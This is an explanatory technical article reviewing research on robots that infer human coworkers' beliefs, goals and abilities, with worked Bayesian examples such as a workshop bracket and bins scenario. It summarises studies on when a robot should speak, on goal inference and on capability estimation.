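The robot in *An Implemented Theory of Mind to Improve Human-Robot Shared Plans Execution* (Devin and Alami, 2016) tracks a person's beliefs about the surroundings, as well as her actions, goals and plans. If she misses something while the two are carrying out a shared plan, the robot can tell her about it. This suits unforeseeable interruptions, such as a phone call. But as Favier, Shekhar and Alami point out in *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning*, the robot can only react once she has missed something. Many absences are predictable, such as when the job requires her to fetch something from the next room, and the robot can then work out beforehand what she will miss.

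Favier and colleagues' planner tracks what a coworker knows or wrongly believes. In their main example, a robot and a person cook pasta. The robot has to turn on the stove, either of them can salt the water, and the person has to fetch the pasta from another room and pour it in. The robot also has to clean the counter, which doesn't affect the cooking.

For each fact, the planner stores its true value, the value the person believes, the place it belongs to, and whether someone in that place can see it. Anyone in the kitchen can see that the stove is on, for example. Nobody can see salt in water, so a person learns about it only by adding it or by being there when the robot adds it. The planner uses the place and visibility of each fact to update the person's beliefs automatically, so a designer does not have to specify how every action affects everyone's beliefs.

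Suppose the robot turns on the stove, salts the water and cleans the counter while its coworker is away. When she returns, she sees that the stove is on, but she still has false beliefs about the salt and the counter. To decide which of these matter, the planner works out her next action twice, once from its record of her beliefs and once from the robot's own. She might add salt based on her beliefs, but would pour in the pasta if she shared the robot's. Favier and colleagues call a false belief "relevant" if it changes her next action, as the one about the salt does. The one about the counter doesn't, so the robot leaves it uncorrected.

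The robot can tell her that it has added the salt. If she has several false beliefs, the planner searches for the smallest set of facts that would correct her next action. Alternatively, the robot can wait to add the salt until she is back in the kitchen and can watch, so the false belief never arises.

The test used 1,536 problems in three tasks: cooking pasta, packing boxes and servicing a car. The new planner solved them all. The group's previous planner solved every problem in which the person's beliefs were right at the start, but only 7.1 percent of those in which they were wrong. The previous planner needs specially written action descriptions to handle differing beliefs, and the test did not supply them. That makes it an easy baseline to beat, so the figures on communication are more informative. At least 87.5 percent of the problems involved a false belief at some point, but the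 robot spoke in only 72.6 percent of the plans, or 68.1 percent when it had the option of waiting. When it didn't correct a false belief, the belief didn't matter or the person could see the truth for herself.

The planner makes the strong assumption that the robot and the person take turns acting, though *Reasoning on Human Beliefs and Decisions and Integrating their Anticipation* removes this limit with a model of simultaneous action. It also assumes that the person is always certain of her beliefs, even when they are wrong, and that she can't learn from an object's absence. If she wrongly believes the pasta is in the kitchen and doesn't find it there, the planner still records her as believing it's there until the robot tells her otherwise.

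*Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* (Shvo, Hari and colleagues, 2022) uses a richer representation that can include second-order beliefs, such as the worker's belief that the robot knows where the bracket is. Its technical appendix sets out a logic in which a person's beliefs can be false but cannot contradict one another, and people always know what they believe. When the records differ in a way that matters, the robot adds resolving the difference to its goal and gives that goal to an ordinary planner. The group has demonstrated its theory-of-mind work on Pepper, a humanoid robot, in videos on the University of Toronto's *Epistemic Planning and Reasoning* page.

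According to Favier and colleagues, a related system by Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith can resolve a misconception by talking or by acting on the world. In the workshop, the robot could make the worker's belief true by putting the bracket back in bin A. However, the system needs everyone's plans and beliefs in advance.

### When is it worth speaking?

Favier and colleagues' robot deals with any false belief that changes the person's next action, even if the consequences are small. They leave it to future work to weigh the overall harm. That calculation is simple if the designer can put a number on how bad each outcome is.

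Suppose that telling the worker about the bracket takes three seconds of her time, and that a trip to the wrong bin wastes 20. If *p* is the probability that she has a false belief about the bracket, silence costs 20*p* seconds on average. The robot should speak when this is more than the cost of speaking:

20*p* > 3, so *p* > 3/20 = 15 percent

In general, the threshold is the time lost by speaking divided by the time lost to the mistake. If she is on the phone and an interruption would take ten seconds of her time, the robot should speak only when *p* is above 50 percent. If the mistake would ruin a part that takes ten minutes to replace, a three-second warning is worthwhile even if *p* is only half a percent.

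This assumes that she is about to fetch the bracket. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that she will need it today, she loses just two seconds on average even when the robot is certain that her belief is false. The robot should then keep quiet for now and can speak when she starts a step that uses the bracket. But if it waits, she may set off before it can tell her.

The robot could also have left the bracket in bin A until she came back. If that delayed its own work by less than three seconds, waiting would have wasted the least time. Otherwise, the best choice depends on how much the robot's time is worth compared with hers.

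The three seconds include only the time she spends listening, not any irritation at hearing what she already knows or any benefit from understanding the robot better. Angelopoulos et al. (2025) report findings that a robot is more transparent to people and causes fewer misunderstandings when it considers their beliefs and desires.

### When the robot is unsure what she saw

The robot needs a probability to use the threshold, but the records so far contain only definite entries. *Bayesian Theory of Mind for False Belief Understanding in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hellou, Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2023) uses probabilities instead. In its scenario, a searcher puts a toy in one of two boxes, and a trickster may move it to the other.

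The robot treats the searcher as someone who updates her own beliefs by Bayes' rule. Let *b*ₜ(*y*) be the probability she gives at time *t* to the toy being in box *y*. In slightly simplified notation, the update is:

*b*ₜ(*y*) ∝ P(*o* | *x*, *y*) × Σ P(*y* | *y′*) × *b*ₜ₋₁(*y′*)

Here *x* is where she is standing, *o* is what she sees from there, and the sum runs over the boxes *y′* where the toy could have been a moment earlier. The sign ∝ means the robot rescales the results to add up to one.

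To use invented numbers, suppose she has just put the toy in box 1 and is 100 percent sure it is there. She leaves, expecting a 5 percent chance that someone will move it to box 2 while she is out. When she returns, she thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the toy is in box 1 and a 5 percent chance that it is in box 2. Seeing the closed boxes doesn't change these probabilities, because the boxes look the same wherever the toy is. If she had stayed and watched the toy go into box 2, she would have ruled out box 1.

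The robot combines these beliefs with her movements to infer whether she wants the toy. In the demonstration with Pepper, the searcher ended up next to the original box in both conditions. When she had been out during the swap, the robot pointed to the box that now held the toy. When she had watched the swap, she was standing by a box she knew was empty, so the robot inferred that she wasn't interested in the toy and said so. Without a record of her beliefs, the robot would have had no reason to treat the two cases differently.

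Hellou and colleagues also ran 500 simulated sequences, each with eight visits to the boxes. They varied how often the searcher had a false belief, and the model's estimates changed accordingly. For example, when she had a false belief half the time, the model attributed one to her about half the time. These overall rates do not measure how many individual judgements were right. The model was worse at inferring what she wanted. When she wanted the toy on half of her visits and the researchers counted every position in the room, it inferred an interest less than 40 percent of the time. They attributed this to the searcher's movements, which reveal little until she approaches a box.

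In the workshop, the robot must also account for its uncertainty about what the worker saw. Suppose both bins are visible from the storeroom door. The robot estimates a 60 percent chance that she was near the door when it moved the bracket and, if so, a 70 percent chance that she noticed. The probability that she knows about the move is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 percent, so there is a 58 percent chance that she has a false belief about where the bracket is. Staying silent would waste 11.6 seconds on average, so the robot should speak.

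If she comes back and heads for bin B before the robot can say anything, the robot updates its estimate. Suppose a worker who knows about the move would go that way 90 percent of the time, and one who doesn't would do so 10 percent of the time, for some other reason. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she has a false belief falls to 0.058 / (0.058 + 0.378), or about 13 percent. That is just under the threshold, so the robot should now stay quiet.

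### Comparing the estimates with real people's answers

None of the studies described so far checked a system's record against what real people believed. Kolb and Feigh (2024) made this check in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, using a video game in which a person and a simulated robot cook soup together. The players could see only a few squares ahead. Every 30 seconds, the game stopped for two multiple-choice questions, such as where the nearest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make. Kolb and Feigh then replayed the games of 30 participants, built a belief record for each player, and compared the answers it implied with the player's actual answers.

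When the robot had a full view of the kitchen, its predictions scored between 55 and 75 percent on average, with half credit for near misses. If a similar error rate left one in four entries in the workshop robot's record wrong, the robot should tell the worker about the bracket even when the record indicates that she knows.

Most of the players' errors were about things they had been able to see. When Kolb and Feigh scored the answers against the true state of the kitchen instead of what had been in the players' view, the results were almost the same. A robot that assumed its teammate knew everything would therefore have predicted the answers about as well as one that tracked what the teammate could see. Players soon came across most of the changes that mattered, but they didn't always notice, understand or remember them, and a record of what was in view can't represent those failures.

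Kolb and Feigh expected the predictions to get much worse when the robot's own view was limited, but they tried 14 fields of view and found no significant drop. They credit the rules the robot used to reconcile conflicting observations, such as deducing from a new soup which ingredients had gone into it. The game also helped, because the robot always knew where its teammate was. A limited view still caused some errors, and a robot that misses an event will usually be wrong about both what happened and what its teammate believes. In one case, a player put a plate on a counter out of the robot's sight, and the robot's record of the kitchen and its record of the player's beliefs both still had the player holding the plate.

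### From a game to a house

In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026) moved the problem to a simulated three-dimensional house, where the robot has only a depth camera and a map of where things were at the start. The person goes out, someone moves most of the objects, and the person returns and walks through the rooms with the robot following. Whenever the robot catches sight of the person, it does the following:

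1. It estimates which way the person is facing from the hips and shoulders, because head direction is hard to measure from across a room.
2. It fills in the path since the last sighting by computing a likely route.
3. It works out which objects the person could have seen along that route, allowing for walls, and adds these to the person's record.

The robot's estimate of where the person believed each object was had an average error of about 0.36 metres. This is accurate enough to tell that someone is thinking of the wrong room, but may not be enough to tell which of two neighbouring bins they have in mind. Kolb and colleagues replaced the robot's object detection, its reading of the person's pose and its guesses about the route with perfect information from the simulator, and the error hardly changed. They attribute the remaining error to inaccuracies in the simulator, to the way the robot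 matches the objects it sees to those it remembers, and to events outside its view. The simulator alone accounted for more than a third of the error.

The simulated person in this test noticed and remembered everything in view, so the result does not account for the lapses that caused most of the trouble in the cooking game. The error would probably be larger with real people. The system also ran on a physical robot, which could maintain both records despite hardware limitations, but the accuracy figures come from the simulation.

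Kolb and colleagues then used the records to decide what the robot should mention. The robot listed the objects that the person was wrong about and used a language model to pick those relevant to an activity such as cooking. When the model was given one object at a time, 77 percent of its picks were relevant, but it found only 41 percent of the relevant objects. When it was given the whole list at once, it found 86 percent of them, but only 56 percent of its picks were relevant. They prefer the first version because they expect people to mind irrelevant remarks more than missing ones.

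With the workshop's timings, however, the talkative version would do better than the cautious one. If there are 100 relevant objects, each remark takes three seconds, and each relevant object the robot fails to mention wastes 20, the cautious version would lose about 1,340 seconds and the talkative one about 740. Saying nothing would lose 2,000. Mentioning every object on the robot's lists would take even longer, about 3,750 seconds, because only about 8 percent of them were relevant. The cautious version would be better only if irrelevant remarks did much more harm than the time they take, for example by making people stop listening.

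### When the robot's record is wrong

Favier and colleagues' planner assumes that the robot's own record is always right. In a real workshop, a third person could put the bracket back in bin A while the robot is facing the other way. If a worker then correctly believed the bracket was in bin A, the robot would tell her she was mistaken.

The chance that the robot is wrong changes the threshold for speaking. Suppose the worker is heading for bin A, the robot's record has the bracket in bin B, and the robot is right with probability *r*. If it stays silent, she loses an average of 20*r* seconds. If it speaks and she follows its advice, she loses three seconds plus an average of 20(1 − *r*) seconds for the times it sends her to the wrong bin. Speaking is better only if *r* is above 57.5 percent. When the robot is less sure, it would do better to look in the bin first, or to tell her when it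 last saw the bracket and let her judge.

Researchers in automated planning call the process of bringing two differing accounts into line "model reconciliation". Earlier versions mostly had the robot explain itself to a person whose beliefs it already had on file. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, let the person correct the robot as well. They work with a robot arm on a wheelchair, which helps people with severe motor impairments with everyday tasks. The robot keeps no full record of the user's beliefs. It waits for the user to ask why something is not possible, and a language model compares the question with the robot's own records in four steps:

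1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all? If someone asks about a toy pineapple that is not in its database, it explains that it doesn't know the object.
2. Is the action possible after all? If so, there is no real disagreement, and it tells the user to go ahead.
3. Has it located such an object here? It may know about mugs but have no purple one in its current record.
4. Is a condition for the action missing? It can't pour from a flask, for instance, if its record does not show the flask in its gripper. If no condition is missing, it explains that it has never learned the action.

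The user can accept or reject the explanation. If the robot explains that the microwave is closed and the user replies that it is open, the robot changes its record. If the robot has overlooked an object, it searches the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If it still can't find the object, it adds the object based on what the user says and asks the user to steer the arm there so that it can store the position. Users need an expert's help to fix the first kind of gap or to teach the robot a new action.

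Besch and colleagues tested this on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. The robot was right every time it had to explain that an object was missing from its record. It correctly explained missing conditions 78.8 percent of the time, and 78.1 percent of its suggestions for finding an object were right. Many errors in explaining conditions came from odd names in the robot's database. For example, a kitchen cabinet was stored under its IKEA product name, and the language model sometimes mistook it for an IKEA bag. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised accuracy on these explanations to 92.4 percent. A model given only the camera image and the question did considerably worse in all the tests, so the robot's records added useful information that the image lacked. The researchers wrote the test conversations themselves and have not yet tested the system in a user study.

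When the robot and the user disagree about whether the microwave is open, the robot accepts the user's answer. This makes sense when the user is sitting in front of the microwave, but the worker who comes back from the storeroom is just as sure that the bracket is in bin A. If the robot changed its record of the bracket's location whenever she objected, it would replace a correct entry with her false belief. Its record of what she has seen can help it decide whether to accept her correction. She was away when the bracket moved, so her objection is no evidence of where it is now. If she has just opened bin A and found the bracket inside, the robot should update the location.

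## How can a robot infer what a coworker is trying to do?

The calculations about the bracket mostly took the worker's goal as known, but a robot usually has to infer it from what she does.

### Planning in reverse

A planner starts from a goal and works out which actions would reach it. To infer a goal, a robot can reverse this. For each goal the worker might have, it works out what she would probably do, and then it compares the results with what she did. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this as an account of how people understand one another. By Bayes' rule:

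P(*g* | *a*₁ … *aₙ*) ∝ P(*g*) × P(*a*₁ | *s*₁, *g*) × … × P(*aₙ* | *sₙ*, *g*)

Here *g* is a possible goal, *a*₁ to *aₙ* are the actions so far, and *s*₁ to *sₙ* are the situations in which she took them. P(*g*) is the prior, and each of the other factors is the likelihood of one action given that goal. The robot computes the product for every goal on its list and rescales the results as before.

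To get those factors, the robot assumes that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals well. A common formula is:

P(*a* | *s*, *g*) = e^(*β* × *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*)) / Σ e^(*β* × *Q*(*s*, *a′*, *g*))

*Q* measures how well an action serves the goal, and the sum runs over every action she could have taken. When the parameter *β* is zero, she acts at random, and the higher it is, the more often she picks the best action. The formula has the same form as the one for selecting rules in ACT-R, with *β* in place of 1/τ.

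Suppose the worker is in the aisle between bin A and bin B, and *Q* is minus the number of steps she would still have to walk. If she wants something from bin A, a step towards it leaves her two steps better off than a step the other way. If the robot starts with no idea which bin she wants, its conclusion depends heavily on *β*:

| *β* | How strongly one step towards A favours A | Belief in A after one step | After two steps |
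|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 94% |
| 1 | 7 to 1 | 88% | 98% |
| 3 | 403 to 1 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

If *β* were 3, a single step to let a trolley pass would make the robot almost certain of the wrong bin, while at 0.2 she might reach the bin before the robot was confident which one she wanted. The right value also varies between workers, since newcomers still learning where things are will wander more.

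The robot has to compute *Q* from its record of what the worker believes. Otherwise, it would count her walk to bin A for the bracket as evidence that she doesn't want it.

This approach also works when the workplace changes. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe used it to predict what an agent would do in new situations or when obstacles changed. A robot that had only memorised people's usual paths would have to relearn them whenever someone moved a workbench.

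### Workers who do the same job in different ways

Two workers can share a goal and still want different things from the robot. In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2015), Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied a job in which an industrial arm holds a box while a person refinishes one side of it. Everyone wants a finished surface, but the most comfortable position for the box varies from worker to worker.

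The researchers expected a few dominant strategies to cover most people, so they had the robot infer a human type. This is a group of people who tend to do a task in the same way, used as a hidden variable. An earlier version of the work, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, defines the type by what a person wants the robot to do, whereas most previous models inferred what people intended to do themselves. The method has five steps:

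1. Fifteen people demonstrated the task by specifying their own actions and the ones they wanted from the robot.
2. A program sorted the demonstrations into groups. Starting from a random guess, it assigned each demonstration to the group whose typical sequence of actions fitted it best. Then it recalculated what was typical of each group, and it repeated both steps until the groups stopped changing. It ended up with four groups, which differed in whether the box went left or right and whether the robot tilted and lowered it.
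3. For each group, the program learned how desirable each box position was, using inverse reinforcement learning. This technique looks for a set of scores that would lead a planner to behave much as the people in the demonstrations did.
4. A planner used these scores to work out what the robot should do for any box position and any degree of uncertainty about the type. This is a POMDP in which only the type is hidden. With 726 box positions and four types, it had 2,904 states.
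5. With a new partner, the robot tracked the person's hand, updated the probability of each type, and moved the box to suit.

Thirty-six other people then tried three versions of the robot. One followed spoken commands. Another inferred the person's type but used scores that an expert had written by hand, and the third used the learned types and scores. The researchers analysed the results for 30 participants, with standard deviations in brackets:

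| Robot | Time to finish (seconds) | Time the person was idle (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 107.4 (33.0) | 89.8 (33.7) |
| Types with hand-written scores | 111.4 (8.85) | 92.9 (7.67) |
| Learned types and scores | 102.8 (8.33) | 85.2 (8.3) |

The differences between the averages were not statistically significant. With every robot, people spent more than four-fifths of the time idle. Finishing times varied much less with the learned model than with commands, which would make a production line easier to schedule.

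The benefit also varied across the four positions each participant worked from. At the far left, a few simple moves brought the box into place, and giving commands was significantly faster. At two of the other positions, where the right moves were harder to work out, the robot with learned types was faster. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing that times varied by position, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

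Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it inferred their type than when it followed commands, as expected, because a robot waiting for a command doesn't anticipate anything. They also found the robot with learned scores more responsive than the one with hand-written scores. This comparison is fairer because both robots inferred types. But some participants preferred to stay in control, and those who gave commands quickly tended to like doing so.

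The experiment provides little evidence about lasting differences between workers. Every participant used all four standing positions, and the position determined where they wanted the box, so the types mostly reflected where someone was standing. A robot with one preset box placement for each standing position might have done just as well, but the study didn't test one.

### Workers who do not want help

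A robot can infer a person's goal correctly and still offer help the person doesn't want. In *Toward Integrating Theory of Mind into Adaptive Decision-Making of Social Robots*, Görür, Rosman and colleagues (2017) criticise the common assumptions that everything a person does serves a goal the robot knows about and that people always accept help. Someone who looks at a pair of glasses may be thinking about something else, or may want the glasses but not want the robot to fetch them, perhaps because they expect the robot to break them.

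For each action the person might be carrying out, the robot in their design estimates one of six states: not ready, ready, in progress, help needed, done or aborted. It relies on four observations:

- whether the conditions for the action are in place
- whether what the person is doing is relevant to it
- whether its effects have appeared
- whether the person has reacted to the robot with approval, disapproval or neither

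The researchers treat this last observation as the person's emotional state, which they define narrowly as what the person thinks of the robot's behaviour.

In one example, the conditions for an action aren't in place and the person is doing something unrelated, so the robot estimates the action's status as "not ready". When the person does something relevant, the estimate changes to "in progress". Two steps later the conditions are still missing, so the robot changes its estimate to "help needed" and offers assistance. The person refuses and is no longer doing anything relevant, so the robot changes its estimate to "aborted" and concludes that it had assumed the wrong goal.

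If the person had refused but carried on with the action, the robot would have gone back to "in progress" and concluded that they wanted to do it alone. The robot should hold back in both cases, but it needs to look for another goal only in the first. A POMDP planner uses these estimates to decide whether to offer help. Disapproval lowers the planner's score, so the robot must be quite sure that someone needs help before offering it.

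The state estimates were 94 percent accurate on 100 sequences generated with the same model. The test therefore shows that the software works as intended, but not whether real people behave as the model assumes.

*Social Cobots* (Görür, Rosman and colleagues, 2018) later reported that a robot with such a model collaborated more efficiently and naturally. However, in *Anticipatory Bayesian Policy Selection for Online Adaptation of Collaborative Robots*, Görür, Rosman and Albayrak note that the more behaviours a single model covers, the longer it takes to settle on the right one. They instead had the robot choose from a set of ready-made policies, based on the kind of worker it seemed to be dealing with.

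The group's *FABRIC* (2021) presents a framework for robots that also anticipate workers' mistakes. It uses a type of POMDP to adapt to what a worker does in the short term. The robot may not be able to choose the right response from a mistake alone, since a novice and a tired expert could make the same one. The novice may need instruction, while the expert may just need the robot to take over some of the work.

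### Goals that change midway

The formula for planning in reverse assumes that all the worker's actions serve one goal, so early actions count as much as recent ones. If she switches goals, the robot won't infer the new one until the evidence for it outweighs the evidence from her earlier actions.

Suppose the robot is 99 percent sure that the worker is pursuing goal A. She then switches to goal B, and each new action is four times as likely under B as under A. If the robot assumes that her goal never changes, it multiplies the odds of B by four after each action, from 1:99 to 4:99, 16:99, 64:99 and 256:99, so it favours B only after the fourth action.

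The alternative is to allow for a change before each action. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, use this rule:

new *b*(*g*) = *κ* × *b*(*g*) + (1 − *κ*) / (*m* − 1) × (1 − *b*(*g*))

Here *b*(*g*) is the robot's belief in goal *g*, *κ* is the chance that the person keeps the same goal, and *m* is the number of goals on the list. After this adjustment, the robot applies Bayes' rule to the new action as usual.

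With two goals and a 10 percent chance of change, the belief in B rises from 1 percent to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 10.8 percent before the worker has done anything new. Her next action raises it to 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.892), or 33 percent. After one more, the robot favours B:

| New actions that fit B | Belief in B, fixed goal | Belief in B, 10% chance of change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 4% | 33% |
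| 2 | 14% | 69% |
| 3 | 39% | 88% |
| 4 | 72% | 94% |

The gap widens the longer she has worked on A. If the robot starts out treating A and B as equally likely and sees ten actions that each favour A by four to one, the fixed-goal version needs eleven actions that favour B just as strongly before it rates B as more likely, while the version that allows for change still needs only two.

However, two stray actions can also mislead the robot. If the worker goes to bin B to put away a tool and tidy the lid, the robot may drop a correct belief about her goal. It also never becomes fully certain. When actions favour a goal by only four to one, its belief in that goal levels off at about 96 percent.

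A sensible value for *κ* depends on how often the robot updates. Huang and colleagues set it at 0.99 for a robot that updates 30 times a second, which implies a 26 percent chance that the person changes goals at least once within a second. To avoid reacting when a hand merely passes a location, the robot treats the person as working there only after its belief in that location has stayed above 80 percent for two seconds.

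### Goals at more than one level

Huang and colleagues built this rule into a robot that helps people join four pairs of wire connectors. The person lines up each pair, in any order, and the robot pushes the two parts together. The robot can't reliably detect a failed push, so the person has to notice it and guide the arm by hand for another try.

The robot tracks two levels of intention. The lower level is where the person is reaching, which can be one of the four work locations, the spare parts area, or the robot's own gripper. The upper level is whether the person wants to work separately or guide the arm. To update the upper level, the robot averages how well the lower-level goals under each option explain the hand's movement, giving more weight to the more probable goals. It then multiplies the probabilities from the two levels. If there is an 80 percent chance that someone wants to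 work separately, and a 60 percent chance that they would then be reaching for location 2, the chance that they are reaching for location 2 is 48 percent.

When a person's hand approaches the gripper, the robot moves to meet it. Because the person may only be reaching past the gripper, the full system keeps checking until the person touches the arm, and it returns to its own work if the hand moves elsewhere.

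Ten participants tried four versions of the robot, six times each:

| Robot | Time (seconds) | Failed assemblies per trial | Average force by the person (newtons) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works separately, no second try | 103 | 1.84 | none | 2.6 |
| Guided by hand throughout | 64 | 0 | 9.42 | 3.4 |
| Switches between the two, no check | 171 | 0 | 1.33 | 3.5 |
| Switches and checks | 167 | 0 | 1.03 | 4.0 |

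With the full system, participants completed the assemblies with little physical effort, but they took more than two and a half times as long as when they guided the arm by hand. They still rated the system more efficient than the two simple robots, at 2.7 out of 5 compared with 1.6 and 2.0. They may have been judging their own effort more than the time. They gave it a lower average safety score than the simple robots, but the difference wasn't significant.

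Checking helped most when the robot had misread someone. In trials with at least one such mistake, the version that checked averaged 178 seconds, compared with 202 for the version that didn't. Participants also gave the checking version a higher rating for recognising whether they wanted to guide the arm (4.7 versus 3.7).

It is harder to tell how much inferring goals contributed, because neither simple robot could switch between working separately and being guided by hand. A robot with a button for switching would have been a tougher comparison, and it would never have mistaken a passing hand for a request. The study also doesn't measure the benefit of allowing for changes in goals, because none of the versions assumed that goals stay fixed.

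### Actions that fit several goals

A coworker who is chopping vegetables could be starting a stew or a salad. If the action is equally likely under both goals, seeing it doesn't change the robot's estimate of their relative odds.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, designed a robot that encourages people to reveal their goal sooner. It looks for differentiating actions, which serve only a few of the remaining possible goals, and tries to leave those to the person. Suppose someone might be making a smoothie, a parfait or oatmeal with fruit. Fetching berries helps with all three, fetching yogurt with two, and switching on the blender with one. The robot therefore fetches the berries. Once the shared steps are done, the person's next action is more likely to reveal the goal. The system plans three actions ahead and takes two to five seconds to choose each of its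 own actions.

It also has to decide which past actions still matter after a change of goal. Ghose and colleagues give the example of a mason whose robot has brought water and buckets and is mixing mortar when a storm moves the work indoors. The water and buckets are still useful for cleaning, but more mortar would be a waste. Their robot handles such a change in three steps:

1. It keeps several candidate sets of past actions that might still belong to the current goal, and adds each new action to all of them.
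2. If none of the sets fits any single goal, it concludes that the goal has changed.
3. It then drops past actions, starting with those that appear in the fewest plans, until the rest fit a goal together with the latest action.

The researchers tested the system on 30 recipes with a simulated cook. In the trials where the cook changed goals, they tested all 870 possible switches from one recipe to another. They compared the system with three other methods. One, a Bayesian filter by Jain and Argall, allows for changing goals but only observes the person, using a short history of actions. The other two choose actions that should reveal the person's goal, but they assume it never changes.

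When the cook kept to one recipe, both the new method and the Bayesian filter made their last wrong guess about halfway through. When the cook switched recipes, the new method settled on the right one sooner than all three alternatives, even when the cook had a 10 percent chance of making a mistake at each step. It also added few steps to the 28.7 that the recipes required on average. The simulated cook followed the same set of recipes that the robot had learned from, so a person with an unusual way of making parfait would be a harder test.

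In a demonstration with a physical robot, one of the researchers began making a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait by putting yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The robot quickly recognized the change and fetched oatmeal, while the Bayesian filter didn't recognize it until the last step. This was a single demonstration by someone who knew the system.

Ghose and colleagues want robots to detect a change of goal without being told, because a mason next to loud machinery may have no way to tell them. In their cooking experiments, however, the person said each action aloud so the robot could register it. A person who can do that could also name the new dish, such as a parfait. On a noisy site, the robot would have to recognise actions by camera, and its errors would make a change of goal harder to detect.

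### Goals missing from the list

Both 2025 systems choose from a fixed list of goals, so some goal always ranks as the most likely, even if none on the list explains what the worker is doing.

Suppose the robot's list of possible goals contains only getting the bracket from bin A and getting the screws from bin B, and the worker walks to the window to let in some air. Someone who wanted the bracket would go that way 2 percent of the time, and someone who wanted the screws would do so 1 percent of the time. If the robot started from even odds, it would now be 67 percent sure that she wanted the bracket, even though her action is very unlikely under either goal.

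Ghose and colleagues' robot would make a different mistake if someone cooked a dish that wasn't on its list. The person's actions would soon stop fitting any single recipe, and the robot would interpret this as a change of mind, possibly several times in one meal. Görür and colleagues' 2017 design does allow for unknown goals. If the person is busy with something unrelated to the object in question, the robot can infer that they have some other intention and wait.

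A simple remedy is to add "something else" to the list and assume that a worker with an unlisted goal is equally likely to go anywhere, which means a 20 percent chance for each place in a workshop with five. If "something else" has a prior of 10 percent and the bracket and the screws have 45 percent each, the walk to the window raises the probability of "something else" to 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.02 + 0.45 × 0.01), or about 60 percent. A second action that fits the listed goals just as badly would raise it to about 95 percent.

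If the worker's goal falls under "something else", the robot can't plan specific help, so it should keep out of her way or ask what she is doing. Huang and colleagues suggest that language models could help robots recognise goals that nobody listed in advance.

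## How can a robot judge a coworker's abilities and willingness to adapt?

As on patrol, how a robot should respond when a worker leaves a job undone depends on the reason. She may be unable to do the job, unaware of it, or pursuing another goal.

### What one failure can mean

Capability is how well a person can perform a given kind of action, as distinct from whether they want to. If a worker walks past a heavy casing that belongs on a rack, that is weak evidence about her capability, because she might have other reasons for leaving it. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, give the similar example of someone who leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry. The person may be deliberately dividing the labour, or may be unable to lift the object.

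The robot needs more evidence to separate the explanations. Suppose it starts with all three equally likely and tells her that the casing goes on the rack. In this invented example, a worker who simply didn't know would now put it there 90 percent of the time, one with another goal 30 percent, and one who can't lift it 5 percent. She still leaves the casing where it is. Later she has to move a motor of the same weight for her own work, and she fetches a trolley. A worker who can't lift that weight would fetch one 80 percent of the time, and anyone else 20 percent.

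| Explanation | At the start | She leaves the casing after the robot tells her | She fetches a trolley for the motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can't lift it | 33% | 54% | 83% |
| She didn't know | 33% | 6% | 2% |
| She has another goal | 33% | 40% | 15% |

Telling her nearly rules out ignorance, but it does much less to show whether she is unable to act or has another goal. The motor helps distinguish between those two because this time she clearly wants to move the object.

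### Estimating a success rate

Once the robot knows that she is trying to do a job, it can count how often she succeeds. A uniform prior treats every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely beforehand. After *s* successes and *f* failures, Bayes' rule turns it into a curve called a beta distribution, whose average is:

estimated success rate = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

If she has lifted three casings in four attempts, the estimate is 4/6, or 67 percent. It is lower than the observed 75 percent because the prior acts as one extra success and one extra failure. After only four attempts the estimate is still very uncertain, with a 90 percent chance that her true rate is between 34 and 92 percent.

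Suppose the robot knows from long experience that it succeeds at this job 70 percent of the time. If only one casing is left, the robot should lift it, because 70 percent is higher than her estimated 67 percent and there are no later lifts to plan for. If more are left, finding out how good she is can help the robot decide who should lift the rest. One more success would raise the estimate of her success rate to 71 percent, so she should get the following casing too. A failure would lower it to 57 percent, and the robot would take over. Giving her the next casing increases the expected number of successful lifts once at least four casings are left.

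A colleague with 39 successes in 58 attempts also has an estimate of 67 percent, but one more success would raise it only to 67.2. The robot would learn almost nothing from letting him try, so it should usually lift the casings itself. If a dropped casing could hurt someone, however, the robot may do better to avoid anyone who might fail more often than not. The worker's true rate has a 19 percent chance of being below one half, compared with about half a percent for her colleague. She can therefore be the better choice for a long series of harmless jobs, but he can be better for a single dangerous one, even though their estimates are the same.

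The robot's estimate and decision depend on which failures it counts. If her one failure happened because nobody had told her about the casing's hidden catch, the robot should not count it. That leaves three successes in three attempts, which gives an estimate of 80 percent, so the robot should give her the next casing even if it is the last.

Jobs also differ in difficulty, which a simple count ignores. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes a way to choose which human operator should help a robot recover from a failure. For each ability, the system keeps a range of possible levels for the operator, initially from 0 to 1. The operator gets a full score if the job requires no more than the bottom of the range, and the score falls steadily as the requirement approaches the top. An operator with a range of 0.4 to 0.8 would score 0.5 for a job that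 requires 0.6.

### Abilities that carry over to new tasks

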